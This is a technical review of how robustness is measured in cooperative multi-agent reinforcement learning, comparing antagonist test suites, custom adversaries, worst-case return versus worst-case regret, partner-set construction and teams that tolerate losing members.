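M3DDPG was built for bad conditions, so its last place in the worst-case tests needs an explanation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, worried that agents learn policies that are good only with their training partners. Their method therefore trains each agent as if all the others were working against it. In the notation of *ROMAX* (2021), which proposes a successor, agent $i$ adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_i$ to solve

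$$\max_{\theta_i} \; \min_{a_{-i} \in \mathcal{B}_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $o$ stands for the observations, $a_i$ is the action that agent $i$'s policy selects, and $a_{-i}$ are the actions of all the other agents. The set $\mathcal{B}_{-i}$ limits which actions the others may take. Finding the true minimum is generally intractable, so M3DDPG takes a single gradient step towards it and may find only a locally bad combination of actions. The method thus makes the extreme assumption that all the other agents turn hostile, but it keeps their hostile actions fairly moderate.

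Li, Wu and colleagues originally tested the method in four tasks that mix cooperation and competition, and it clearly beat the existing methods. Phan and colleagues attribute the poor result to agents' dependence on each other. If one agent can't do the job alone, an agent that expects no help rarely earns any reward and has little to learn from. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) had already found the method too pessimistic for problems with a cooperative element.

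However, Phan and colleagues did not test MADDPG, the older algorithm that M3DDPG extends. Part of the failure could come from MADDPG, especially since M3DDPG was designed for continuous actions and agents in these tasks choose between a few discrete moves.

Training for the most extreme case does seem to produce poor teams in these tasks, whatever the reason for M3DDPG's last place. Better evidence for this comes from versions of the researchers' own methods that train one focal agent among antagonists but share most of their design with the versions that did well. The RADAR version improved faster than any other at first, then declined as the antagonists learned to stall the lone focal agent. In 2020, two similar versions of ARTS got noticeably worse after about 3,000 episodes.

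### Foreign agents from the same source

All 40 pools of foreign agents came from variants of RADAR. The cooperative agents came from RADAR without antagonists, and the failure cases used RADAR antagonists at fixed ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. These tests may favor RADAR teams, which had trained with antagonists from almost the same procedure, while the conventional teams had never encountered an antagonist. Phan and colleagues call the comparison fair because all methods face the same test agents, but using the same agents doesn't rule out this advantage.

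Part of RADAR's advantage is legitimate, since the method's purpose is to expose agents to antagonists. Another part might come from familiarity with this particular kind of antagonist, and the experiment can't separate the two. The cooperative strangers also came from a RADAR variant, yet RADAR lost narrowly to conventional methods with them in three tasks, so a shared origin did not guarantee success. This is only weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, though, because that variant had no antagonists and may resemble conventional training more than it resembles RADAR.

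The obvious check is to use antagonists from another source. The paper allows for any training algorithm, and Phan (2023), in *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds domain experts. The 2020 study partly did this by pairing teams with antagonists from different learning algorithms, though all the antagonists were still produced by ARTS. Teams trained at an antagonist ratio of 3/4 also held up well against high ratios of antagonists from the other algorithms.

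Whether the antagonists learn may matter more than how they are made. *Learning to Contest* compared training against one learned defector, a population of four, and a league of them. The resulting teams were statistically indistinguishable, with average exploitation scores of roughly 1.2 to 1.5. Training against a defector with fixed behaviour left the score higher, at 1.8 to 2.2. The comparison used only five runs per method and concerns training rather than testing, but it suggests that a suite of scripted faults would be a poor substitute for learned antagonists.

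In 2020, Phan and colleagues tried to measure directly how well their antagonists exposed flaws. They defined flaw probability as one minus the completion rate, averaged over the teams tested. The best antagonists reached 0.67 in the four-agent factory and 0.71 in the eight-agent one, while agents that acted at random scored lower. The researchers concluded that trained antagonists find flaws more reliably than random replacements do.

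That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The random agents took half of the positions in each test, while the trained antagonists in this comparison took at least three quarters, so the antagonists were more numerous as well as more skilled. The flaw probability also attributes every failure to the antagonists, even though, with eight agents, three of the six kinds of team in the average did badly against everyone, and one never completed a job.

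In the same comparison, training one focal agent against only antagonists taught it little that was useful and produced some of the worst teams. In the four-agent factory, however, those antagonists were the most effective at finding flaws in other teams. It may therefore be better to train test agents and teams with different methods.

### A shared suite or a custom adversary

Even a neutral suite can miss a team's worst case. Its antagonists learned to disrupt their own training partners, and an antagonist trained against the team under test might lower the team's score further. The lowest score in the suite is therefore an upper bound on the worst case, leaving aside sampling error. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by training one member of the team as a traitor, whose reward is the negative of the team's, while freezing the other members.

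Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, turned this into a fuller test. For the adversary, a frozen team is part of the environment, so finding the most harmful behaviour is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They also prove that a worst adversary exists. They trained five teams per method and attacked each member in turn. For teams of four, this meant 20 custom adversaries per method, and the published score is the average over these attacks.

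This reverses the order of operations. Phan and colleagues average over positions and then look for the worst antagonists, while Li, Guo and colleagues look for the worst behaviour in each position and then average. Suppose there are two possible antagonists, X and Y, and two positions that can fail:

| | Replaces A | Replaces B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist X | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Antagonist Y | 5 | 1 | 3 |

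The first method gives 3, because the team's return averages 3 over the two positions with either antagonist. The second gives 1, because whichever robot fails, one of the antagonists can limit the team's return to 1. With the same antagonists, the second method never gives a higher worst case than the first, so scores from the two kinds of test aren't interchangeable.

Besides taking computing time to train, custom adversaries give each team a different opponent, and if an adversary's training goes badly, the team it faces looks more robust than it is. A shared suite avoids this problem because every team faces the same opponents, but it is easier to prepare for, particularly if designers see it in advance.

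Li, Guo and colleagues used both approaches. Besides the custom attacks, they tested methods against adversaries trained to attack a different method. They also tested them with random teammates and corrupted observations. One method they compared theirs with was a version of MAPPO built partly on the idea behind ARTS. In their own method, each agent keeps updating an estimate of which teammate is hostile, based on what it has seen so far. This addresses the weakness of ARTS teams, whose agents had to treat every teammate with the same caution.

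Under attack, the new method came close to the highest possible reward in all three test environments. Without an attack, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO. Averaged over the full range of disturbances, it beat the competitors by about 6% in two environments and by 25% in StarCraft. The StarCraft battle was a fair test of the remaining agents because the team starts with four units against three, which leaves equal numbers after one turns hostile.

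In recordings of the battles, the cautious ARTS-style team sometimes retreated skilfully from enemy fire but split its own fire between two enemies. In one battle, the hostile unit moved forward, two damaged teammates fell back as if it were covering them, and the enemy destroyed a third teammate, which was left exposed. M3DDPG did no better than in the earlier experiments. A hostile unit could lure agents trained with either M3DDPG or plain MADDPG out of the battle, which adds to the suspicion that the older algorithm was part of the problem.

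These tests never had more than one hostile agent, so they leave out the varying ratios that set RADAR apart.

### Similar scoring elsewhere

The practice of scoring focal agents among unfamiliar ones has spread further than the suite itself. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a large collection of games, many of them not fully cooperative, in which trained agents meet a background population they don't know. The main score is the return per focal agent. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Like Phan and colleagues, it leaves the background players out of the score, but for a different reason. Some of its games are zero-sum, so the total return of all players in them is always zero.

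The published returns show how much the result of an evaluation depends on how the returns are summarized. The table lists returns for two learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, in a game called Allelopathic Harvest. The last two columns are calculated from the returns in the two scenarios.

| | Own copies | Scenario 0 | Scenario 1 | Mean of scenarios | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 63.8 | 42.6 | 137.5 | 90.1 | 42.6 |
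| V-MPO | 33.1 | 60.7 | 125.5 | 93.1 | 60.7 |

A3C earns almost twice as much as V-MPO when each plays with copies of itself. With unfamiliar players, the two earn nearly the same on average, but V-MPO does much better in the worst case. Two scenarios are very few for measuring a worst case, but the example comes from ordinary training without antagonists, so such reversals can occur without a test suite designed to produce them.

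Researchers on ad hoc teamwork were slower to adopt the suite, even though it includes both helpful and hostile strangers. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) cite the RADAR paper among work on resilient control but still list evaluation as an unsolved problem. They point out that an agent may have to treat an adversary differently from a partner who is merely unskilled. The suite has competent strangers and determined adversaries but no teammates in between, such as unskilled ones. Fujimoto and colleagues want researchers to state which adversaries can join a team, how often they join and how much they differ from each other. A minimum over 40 test cases depends on all of these choices.

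## Which teammates count, and return versus regret

In the most cramped Overcooked kitchen, a cook who stands in front of the plate dispenser and never moves makes it impossible to serve soup, so the other cook scores zero however well it plays. Including this partner in the test gives every policy a worst-case return of zero, and that measure then can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Any test case in which no policy can score has the same problem.

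An unrestricted adversary, acting as a policy's partner, can easily lower the team's score by playing badly. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage because the adversary shares the reward it destroys. They attacked seven trained policies in a small game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. The unrestricted adversary collected no coins, and all seven policies scored zero, including two that had reached 0.98 in training.

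An evaluator therefore has to decide which partners count before looking for the worst one.

### Keeping saboteurs out of the test

Phan and colleagues use the antagonist ratio to limit how many agents can behave badly. This doesn't help in a two-player game, because a single bad partner is already half the team. Another option is to limit how much harm a bad agent can do. Li and colleagues did this in the test itself by giving an agent's bad behaviour a weight of only 0.2.

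Designers can also choose a team plan that limits the harm a teammate can do. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a kitchen where one cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. They share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot further away. If the onion cook uses the middle pot and the tomato cook uses a private one, they make nine soups, but the tomato cook can spoil the onion cook's soup by adding a wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make one fewer soup, but neither can spoil the other's.

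Most recent work instead restricts the set of partners to competent ones, which requires a definition of competence. Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy a partner might play. Even with this restriction, a self-play policy in Overcooked scored 4.6 with the adversary, compared with 240 with its own partner. The policy had learned to walk clockwise around the kitchen and the adversary walked counterclockwise, so each cook waited for the other to move. Better training could fix this failure, but not one caused by a blocked dispenser.

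Taken literally, though, their condition can accept two teammates who sabotage each other. If one cook blocks the serving hatch for the whole episode, the return is zero whatever the other does, so blocking the plate dispenser is as good a response as any. The same is true in reverse, so both cooks meet the condition. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by counting a partner as competent only if it earns a minimum score of $K$ with its best response.

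A partner can be competent at the start of an episode and become impossible to work with partway through. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but makes a permanent safety stop if anyone comes too close. It passes the test of competence because a partner who keeps clear gets full value from it, but a partner who comes too close once gets nothing more. They therefore want partners to be competent from every state they reach in training, not just from the start. To test this, they built a five-step game in which either player can end the episode at a loss. Partners trained only to maximise regret over whole episodes chose to end it almost every time in more than a third of the 341 possible states, while partners trained under the stricter rule almost never chose to in any state.

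Whether to exclude the robot chef is a practical question. Real robots have safety stops, and an owner who must put new machines next to such a robot would want it in the test.

Leaving partners unrestricted harms training as well as testing. Wang and colleagues included a baseline trained against partners that minimise the return. In a foraging game that requires cooperation, it collected 19% of the apples with unseen teammates, while their own method collected 89.5%. But in a kitchen where each cook has everything it needs, and so can reasonably act as if no help will come, the baseline came first, with 258.6 against 251.7.

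A third approach restricts where the partners come from. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, train a generative model on games between cooperative agents and then freeze it. Their adversary can only choose which partner the model generates, so it can't produce sabotage or any other behaviour the model never learned.

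The Melting Pot protocol does not use an adversary. According to *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025), designers may do almost anything with the game during training, including changing the rewards or giving the agents extra information, but they have no access to a hidden population of test partners. Evaluators then freeze the policy and average its scores over scenarios with these partners. The population contains a saboteur only if its makers put one in. As with any fixed suite, a minimum score over this population covers only the partners in it.

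All these methods decide in advance who may join the team. Regret leaves the set of partners alone and changes the score.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Villin and colleagues define both measures over a set of scenarios $\Sigma$. A scenario $\sigma$ specifies how many copies of the tested policy take part and which fixed policies the other players run. Let $U(\pi,\sigma)$ be the mean return per focal agent when the focal agents run policy $\pi$, and $U^*(\sigma)$ the highest return that any policy could earn in the same scenario. Then

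$$U_{\min}(\pi,\Sigma)=\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}U(\pi,\sigma), \qquad R_{\max}(\pi,\Sigma)=\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\big[\,U^*(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)\,\big]$$

The left-hand measure is the worst-case return (Villin and colleagues say "utility"), and the right-hand one is the worst-case regret. Decision theorists know the two criteria as Wald's and Savage's. They can disagree even with only two partners, as these invented numbers of deliveries show:

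| | With a slow partner | With a fast partner | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 6 | 20 | | |
| Policy 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Policy 2 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 3 |

Policy 1 has the better worst-case return because it makes one more delivery with the slow partner than Policy 2 does. But with the fast partner it makes fewer than half of the possible deliveries, which gives it a worst-case regret of 11. Policy 2 never falls more than three deliveries short of the best possible result.

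Suppose the set of partners also includes one who blocks the entrance, so that every policy scores 0 with that partner. The worst-case return drops to 0 for both policies and no longer distinguishes them. The best response to the blocker also scores 0, so both policies have a regret of 0 with that partner, and their worst-case regrets remain 11 and 3.

Using regret excludes hopeless partners, but not all poor ones. Wang and colleagues show this with a partner that has two possible actions. If it takes one, the team scores 5 whatever the focal agent does. If it takes the other, the team scores 1 or 0, depending on the focal agent. Regret can be above zero only in the second case, so a search for high regret selects the action that limits the team's score to at most 1. They therefore combine regret with a minimum level of competence.

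Zero regret is not a realistic target either. Suppose two robots must fetch different objects and have only one attempt. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. No policy can always succeed with both partners, because the robot must choose an object before it can observe which partner it has.

The policy with the highest mean return also has the lowest mean regret, because the best-response scores are the same for every policy under test. In the table, policy 2 leads by 3.5 deliveries on either measure. Return and regret can rank policies differently only when the evaluator looks at the worst case.

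### A game against the worst mix of partners

A designer who wants a good worst-case return has to choose which partners to train with, and how often. Training with all of them equally often produces a policy that is good for that mix. Villin and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the mix. If $\beta(\sigma)$ is the probability of scenario $\sigma$, the policy should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma)$$

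$\beta$ is called a prior because it represents the designer's beliefs about future partners. Letting the adversary choose a mix of partners gives it no more power than letting it choose a single one, because an average return can't be lower than the lowest return in it. The adversary can also put all the weight on the partner with the lowest return, so a policy that solves the game has the best possible worst-case return on the training scenarios.

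In the warehouse aisle, a robot meets a partner who always swerves left or one who always swerves right. It scores 1 if it swerves the same way and 0 if they crash. A robot that always swerves left has a worst case of 0. One that picks a side at random scores 0.5 on average with either partner. The adversary can hold any robot to 0.5 by making both partners equally likely. So the result is 0.5 whether the robot or the adversary commits first, which in game theory means the game has a value. This matters because the designer doesn't know the real mix of partners, and that mix doesn't depend on the designer's policy.

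The proof generalises this example. A policy that randomises is equivalent to one that draws a deterministic policy at the start of the episode. The expected return is then linear in the probabilities of the deterministic policies and linear in the probabilities of the partners. If there are finitely many of each, the order of moves makes no difference, by the minimax theorem. This argument holds for a single focal agent. It holds for several copies of a policy only if they all use the same random draw, because the return is not linear in their shared policy when they randomise independently.

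Training only against the worst mix the adversary finds can still leave a policy with a poor worst case. In the aisle, the worst mix is half and half, and "always swerve left" scores 0.5 against it, as much as any other policy, but its worst case is still 0. The training algorithm therefore alternates between shifting probability towards partners with whom the policy does badly and improving the policy on the new mix.

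This procedure fails if a possible partner is hopeless, meaning that every policy earns the same low return with it. The adversary would put all the probability on that partner, and the policy would have nothing to learn. Villin and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call non-degeneracy, which requires that in every scenario at least two policies earn different returns. The condition is weak, because a blocker who steps aside long enough to allow one delivery meets it, and the adversary would still choose that partner. The regret version of the game doesn't need the condition. There the adversary chooses the mix with the highest regret, and it gains nothing from hopeless partners because every policy has zero regret with them.

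Assuming nothing about the mix of teammates is extreme. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) proposes a compromise that minimises the worst-case regret over mixes in which rare types stay rare. Its types are the places where an opponent may have hidden a flag, not kinds of teammate, but an evaluator who knows that blockers are rare could use the same idea to stop them from dominating the result.

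### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tried the method on a game small enough for exact calculation. In each of three rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The nine training partners were simple strategies such as always cooperating, always defecting, copying the other player's last move and choosing at random. For the test, the researchers generated 512 new partners by slightly changing the action probabilities of the training partners. In another scenario, the policy plays a copy of itself.

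The comparison included policies trained by self-play and by fictitious play, in which a policy trains with earlier versions of itself.

| Training | Mean return, training partners | Worst return | Worst regret | Mean return, unseen partners | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
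| Best response to a uniform mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| None (random actions) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, the results matched the theory, and each method beat the others on the measure it optimises. Self-play and fictitious play did worse than random actions on every measure.

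The maximin policy has the best worst-case return, but its regret is 9, more than twice that of the regret-trained policy. Both figures come from the scenario where it plays with a copy of itself. The two copies defect three times and earn 3 each, whereas mutual cooperation would have earned them 12 each. During training, the adversary kept choosing the policy's worst partner, which always defects, so the policy rarely played with a cooperative partner and never learned how to respond to one.

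In this set of scenarios, no other policy could have the same worst-case return with a lower worst-case regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To earn 3 against a partner who always defects, a policy must defect in all three rounds. Two copies of such a policy face only defection from each other, so they also defect throughout, and their regret is 9. Better training could still have raised the policy's return with cooperative partners, and therefore its mean return.

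The dilemma is an awkward test for cooperative teams because a player can protect itself only by refusing to cooperate. Cooks who share the reward for every soup don't have to choose between protecting themselves and cooperating.

### Cooking with unseen partners

The second experiment used the Melting Pot version of Overcooked, in which two cooks deliver tomato soup and each sees only part of the kitchen. Every delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers trained two sets of ten partners, one for training the methods and one for testing them, using the same procedure but different random seeds. The partners varied in how much weight they gave the other cook's reward and how strongly they avoided losses. The researchers trained every method three times, with the same training partners and the same budget of 40 million steps. They then tested the policies with the ten unseen partners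 and with the partners that come with Melting Pot.

| Training | Mean return, unseen partners | Worst return | Worst regret | Mean return, Melting Pot partners | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Best response to a uniform mix | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
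| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |
| None (random actions) | 32.2 | 0.0 | 445.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 307.3 |

With unseen partners, maximin training produced almost twice the worst-case return of training on a uniform mix, and a higher mean return. These results showed no sign of the trade-off between mean and worst-case return seen with the dilemma's training partners.

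Regret training came second in most columns. With the Melting Pot partners it did worse than maximin training even on regret, 187.1 against 118.0, where lower is better. With the unseen partners its regret was lower, 248.2 against 266.4, but the standard errors were 28.4 and 10.1, so the difference may be due to chance. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best possible returns were too rough to guide the training.

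By definition, the best response to a uniform mix of the training partners has the highest possible mean return with them. The policy trained for this scored 209.7 with those partners, while the maximin policy scored 266.9, so training on the uniform mix never reached the best response. In one kitchen, the uniform-mix policy made no progress with at least one partner. The adversary's choice of partners seems to have worked as a curriculum that helped the maximin policy learn faster, as Villin and colleagues also suggest. The experiment is good evidence that choosing partners this way improves results when training is limited. It is weaker evidence about whether the worst case is a good goal, because a longer run on the uniform mix might have closed part of the gap.

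Each method also had only three runs, and every run used the same two sets of ten partners. The standard errors therefore include variation from training but not from the choice of test partners.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The maximin policy's worst-case return was 225.3 with its training partners and 66.0 with the unseen ones. A guarantee that covers only the training partners clearly isn't enough, and Villin and colleagues prove one for partners that are close to them. They measure the distance between two partners by comparing their action probabilities in every situation, adding up the differences over all actions, and taking the largest total. Suppose that every real partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some training partner. Then the maximin policy's worst-case return with real partners falls short of its worst case in training by less than

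$$\frac{\epsilon\, T^2\, \lVert\rho\rVert_\infty}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward possible in one step. The number of steps enters as a square because a change in the partner's behaviour affects the reward at that step and can also send the rest of the episode down a different path.

The dilemma experiment used $\epsilon = 0.5$, three rounds and a top payoff of 5. The allowed loss is $0.5 \times 9 \times 5 / 2 = 11.25$, in a game where the return is at most 15. The maximin policy's worst case in training was 3, so the theorem guarantees a return above −8.25, but returns in this game can't be negative. The allowed increase in regret is twice as large, at 22.5, which is more than the whole range of returns.

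The effect of such a change can be much smaller. If a partner who always cooperates moves by 0.5, it still cooperates three quarters of the time. Always defecting against this partner then earns $0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 4$ per round, or 12 in total, down from 15. In the experiment, no method's worst-case return or regret changed by more than 0.7 between the training partners and the new ones. But the 512 new partners were sampled at random, while the theorem also covers the most damaging partner within the allowed distance.

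The bound gets looser as episodes get longer, because the allowed loss is $\epsilon T/2$ as a share of the highest conceivable return, $T\lVert\rho\rVert_\infty$. In an episode of 100 steps, the training partners would have to be within 0.002 of the real ones to keep the allowed loss to a tenth of that maximum. The theorem therefore shows that it matters how close training partners are to the real ones, but its bound is too loose to be useful for realistic tasks.

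The mean return gives no such guarantee, because the real partners might all resemble the worst training partner. The mean return with them would then be as low as the worst case.

### Estimating the best response

An evaluator can calculate worst-case return from test episodes alone. Regret also requires the best possible return in each scenario, and for most tasks the only way to find it is to train a new policy for that scenario. Villin and colleagues trained each best response for 10 million steps. With ten partners and one self-play scenario, that adds up to 110 million steps per kitchen, almost three times the number used to train the policy being evaluated.

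The estimates also tend to be too low. *JaxAHT* (2026), an open-source library for ad hoc teamwork, includes a trained best response for each of its test teammates. Policies trained with many partners sometimes earned more with a teammate than the policy trained for that teammate alone. A difficult partner gives an untrained agent little reward to learn from, so an agent that has already learned to work with others has an advantage.

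This error is largest for difficult partners, where it matters most. If training a best response to such a partner fails, the estimated best return is close to zero, and so is every policy's regret. The partner then seems impossible to work with and drops out of the comparison, although a better policy might have done well with it.

In the table of deliveries, suppose the evaluator's best response to the fast partner reached only 10 instead of 20. Policy 1 would then have a regret of 1 with that partner, which would also be its worst-case regret. Policy 2, with 17 deliveries, would have a regret of −7 with the fast partner and 2 with the slow one, so policy 1 would wrongly rank higher. *JaxAHT* and Wang and colleagues correct for this by raising the estimate whenever a policy beats it. With 17 as the new estimate, policy 1 has a regret of 8 with the fast partner, and policy 2 again ranks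 higher. This correction needs at least one good policy among those tested. If they all fail with a partner, an estimate that is too low goes unnoticed.

Chaudhary and colleagues use each partner's score with a copy of itself as the benchmark, which avoids training best responses. A best response does at least as well as the copy, so this benchmark is never too high, but it can be far too low. For example, two cooks who both only fetch onions make a bad team, even though either would do well with a cook who plates and serves.

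The search for the worst partner can also fail. In the coin game, Lauffer and colleagues trained one rational adversary to minimise return and another to maximise regret. The self-play policy scored 0.96 against the first and 0.16 against the second. Since both adversaries had to be rational, a thorough search for the lowest return should have found a partner at least as harmful as the second. The first adversary's training therefore failed to find the worst partner.

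### How researchers build partner sets

Fictitious co-play, a common way to produce a pool of training partners, saves copies of self-play teams at different stages of their training. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, ten training runs saved at three stages each gave 30 partners with different levels of skill but fairly similar styles, since self-play in the paper's small kitchen environment tends to arrive at similar policies. Such a pool may cover fewer situations than five partners who play in distinct ways.

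Some of the test teammates in *JaxAHT* are hand-written, such as an Overcooked cook that only handles onions. Others come from four training algorithms or from data on human play. For the foraging game, the researchers recorded 1,299 games by 180 people.

They checked the set of teammates in three ways. First, they estimated each teammate's best-response return to see whether it was competent. Second, they paired every teammate with every best response. If the teammates really differ, each should do well with its own best response and worse with the others, and this was mostly the case. But a best response can also fail with other teammates because it is brittle, so they also trained a classifier to recognise each pair from its behaviour. In the kitchen they plotted, most pairs formed separate clusters.

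To compare results across teammates of different ability, *JaxAHT* divides each return by the best-response return for that teammate. In the table of deliveries, policy 1 gets 5/6 of the best-response return with the slow partner and 9/20 with the fast one. *JaxAHT* averages these shares over all teammates, so its main score is still a mean. No training method had the best score on every task. Reporting the lowest share as well would require no extra test episodes.

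A mixed set of test teammates still gives an advantage to agents that trained with similar partners, which also made RADAR's results hard to interpret. Some of the test teammates come from the same algorithms that produce training partners. Wang and colleagues, who used a similar test set, found that fictitious co-play did especially well with teammates trained by ordinary self-play, the same kind it trains with.

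*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates training partners from test partners more strictly. All 80 training partners learned by reinforcement learning, and all the main test partners are hand-written programs. The policies under test are sequence models, which receive a record of the interaction so far and are supposed to adapt to a partner without further training. They didn't adapt, and their returns stayed flat from the first episode with a partner to the last. In familiar kitchens, the two main methods had mean returns of 8.1 and 7.4, compared with 7.4 for random actions. In new kitchens, they had mean returns of 2.6 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random actions. Larger models and longer records made little difference.

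These means depend heavily on which partners are in the set. The test programs belong to four families, ranging from one that contributes almost nothing on its own to one that can do the whole job. The table gives mean returns in two of the familiar kitchens for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, one of the main methods, and for random actions.

| Partner family | First kitchen, trained model | First kitchen, random actions | Second kitchen, trained model | Second kitchen, random actions |
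|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes least | 0.0 | −4.6 | −23.4 | 0.0 |
| Keeps to its own area | 0.0 | −5.0 | −11.1 | 0.0 |
| Follows a fixed sequence | 10.0 | 5.1 | −19.8 | 0.0 |
| Does the whole job | 40.0 | 35.2 | −9.3 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 12.5 | 7.7 | −15.9 | 0.0 |

In the first kitchen, the model earns four fifths of its score with the most capable partner, with whom even random actions earn 35.2. Including that partner raises the mean but doesn't test much teamwork. In the second kitchen, the model did worse than random actions with every family, because it kept delivering wrong orders or otherwise getting in the way.

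 Negative returns are possible because this version of the game penalises wrong deliveries.

The zeros in the first kitchen are harder to interpret. Perhaps no policy could earn much with the partner that contributes least, or perhaps a better policy would have earned more than the model did. Jing and colleagues compare the models with random actions, which give a floor for each partner. Telling these cases apart also requires a ceiling, which is the best-response return for each family in each kitchen.

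## Losing any k members of the team

The result of a test with replacement teammates depends on which replacements the evaluator picks. A test of losses avoids this choice, because each case is just a list of the members who are missing. Let $f(S)$ be the team's mean return over many episodes when only the members in the set $S$ take part. If any $k$ members of a team $T$ with $N$ members can drop out, then

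$$W_k=\min_{B\subseteq T,\;|B|=k} f(T\setminus B), \qquad M_k=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{k}}\sum_{B\subseteq T,\;|B|=k} f(T\setminus B)$$

$W_k$ is the team's worst-case return after losing any $k$ members. $M_k$ is its mean return when every group of $k$ members is equally likely to drop out.

Suppose two teams of four robots watch targets, and a team's return is the number of targets that at least one of its robots covers. In team X, the robots cover 1, 1, 1 and 7 targets, with no overlap. In team Y, two robots cover the same four targets, and the other two both cover a second set of four.

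| Members lost | Team X, mean | Team X, worst case | Team Y, mean | Team Y, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After losing one robot, team X still covers nine targets in three of the four cases. If it loses the robot that covers seven targets, it covers only three, so the mean is 7.5. Team Y covers all eight of its targets whichever robot it loses. There are six ways to lose two robots. Three of them leave team X with two targets, while only two reduce team Y's coverage, by removing both robots that cover the same four targets.

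After one loss, team Y covers half a target more than team X on average and five more in the worst case. As with teams A and B earlier, the more fragile team, here X, still has the higher overall mean if failures are rare. If each robot fails independently with probability $q$, team X covers $10(1-q)$ targets on average and team Y covers $8(1-q^2)$, so X has the higher mean when $q$ is below 1/4.

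$W_k$ is the worst case for exactly $k$ losses. The worst case for up to $k$ losses is the same if adding a member never lowers the return, but this isn't always true of trained teams. In one set of tests by Lamenza and colleagues, a lone drone took 119 seconds on average to finish its mission, two drones took 149, and three took about 85. Judging by these figures, a team of three might do worse after losing one drone than after losing two.

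### Too many losses to test

A team of four has 15 possible groups of survivors, so an evaluator can test them all. A team of 16 can lose four members in 1,820 ways. Testing each for 50 episodes takes 91,000 episodes for every version of the policy. A team of 40 can lose ten members in about 848 million ways.

These counts assume that the members are missing from the start. If each of the four losses can happen at any of nine moments, there are almost 12 million cases instead of 1,820.

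Interchangeable team members require far fewer tests, because only the number of survivors matters. A team of 16 identical robots needs one test for the loss of four. If 12 of the robots carry shelves and four charge batteries, there are five cases to test, from no chargers lost to all four. Identical hardware doesn't make robots fully interchangeable, because their positions also matter. A robot at the entrance to an aisle matters more at that moment than the same model parked at the back. Averaging over random starting positions hides this difference, although it exists in any given episode.

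### Teams that can spare any k members

For some tasks, an evaluator can determine exactly whether a team can withstand losing members, without simulation. Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015), in *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*, call a team $k$-robust if it can still do its required tasks after losing any $k$ members. A task becomes impossible only when everyone capable of it is gone, so a team is $k$-robust exactly when every task has more than $k$ capable members. The evaluator only needs to count the capable members for each task.

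This kind of robustness makes a team more expensive. In an example by Okimoto and colleagues, each of three agents can do a task alone, at costs of 2, 3 and 5. The cheapest team that can do the task costs 2, the cheapest that can spare any one member costs 5, and the cheapest that can spare any two costs 10. With several tasks, deciding whether a budget is enough for a $k$-robust team is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. The paper describes robustness as "for free" because the problem is also NP-complete without it, but this refers to the difficulty of the computation, not the cost of the agents.

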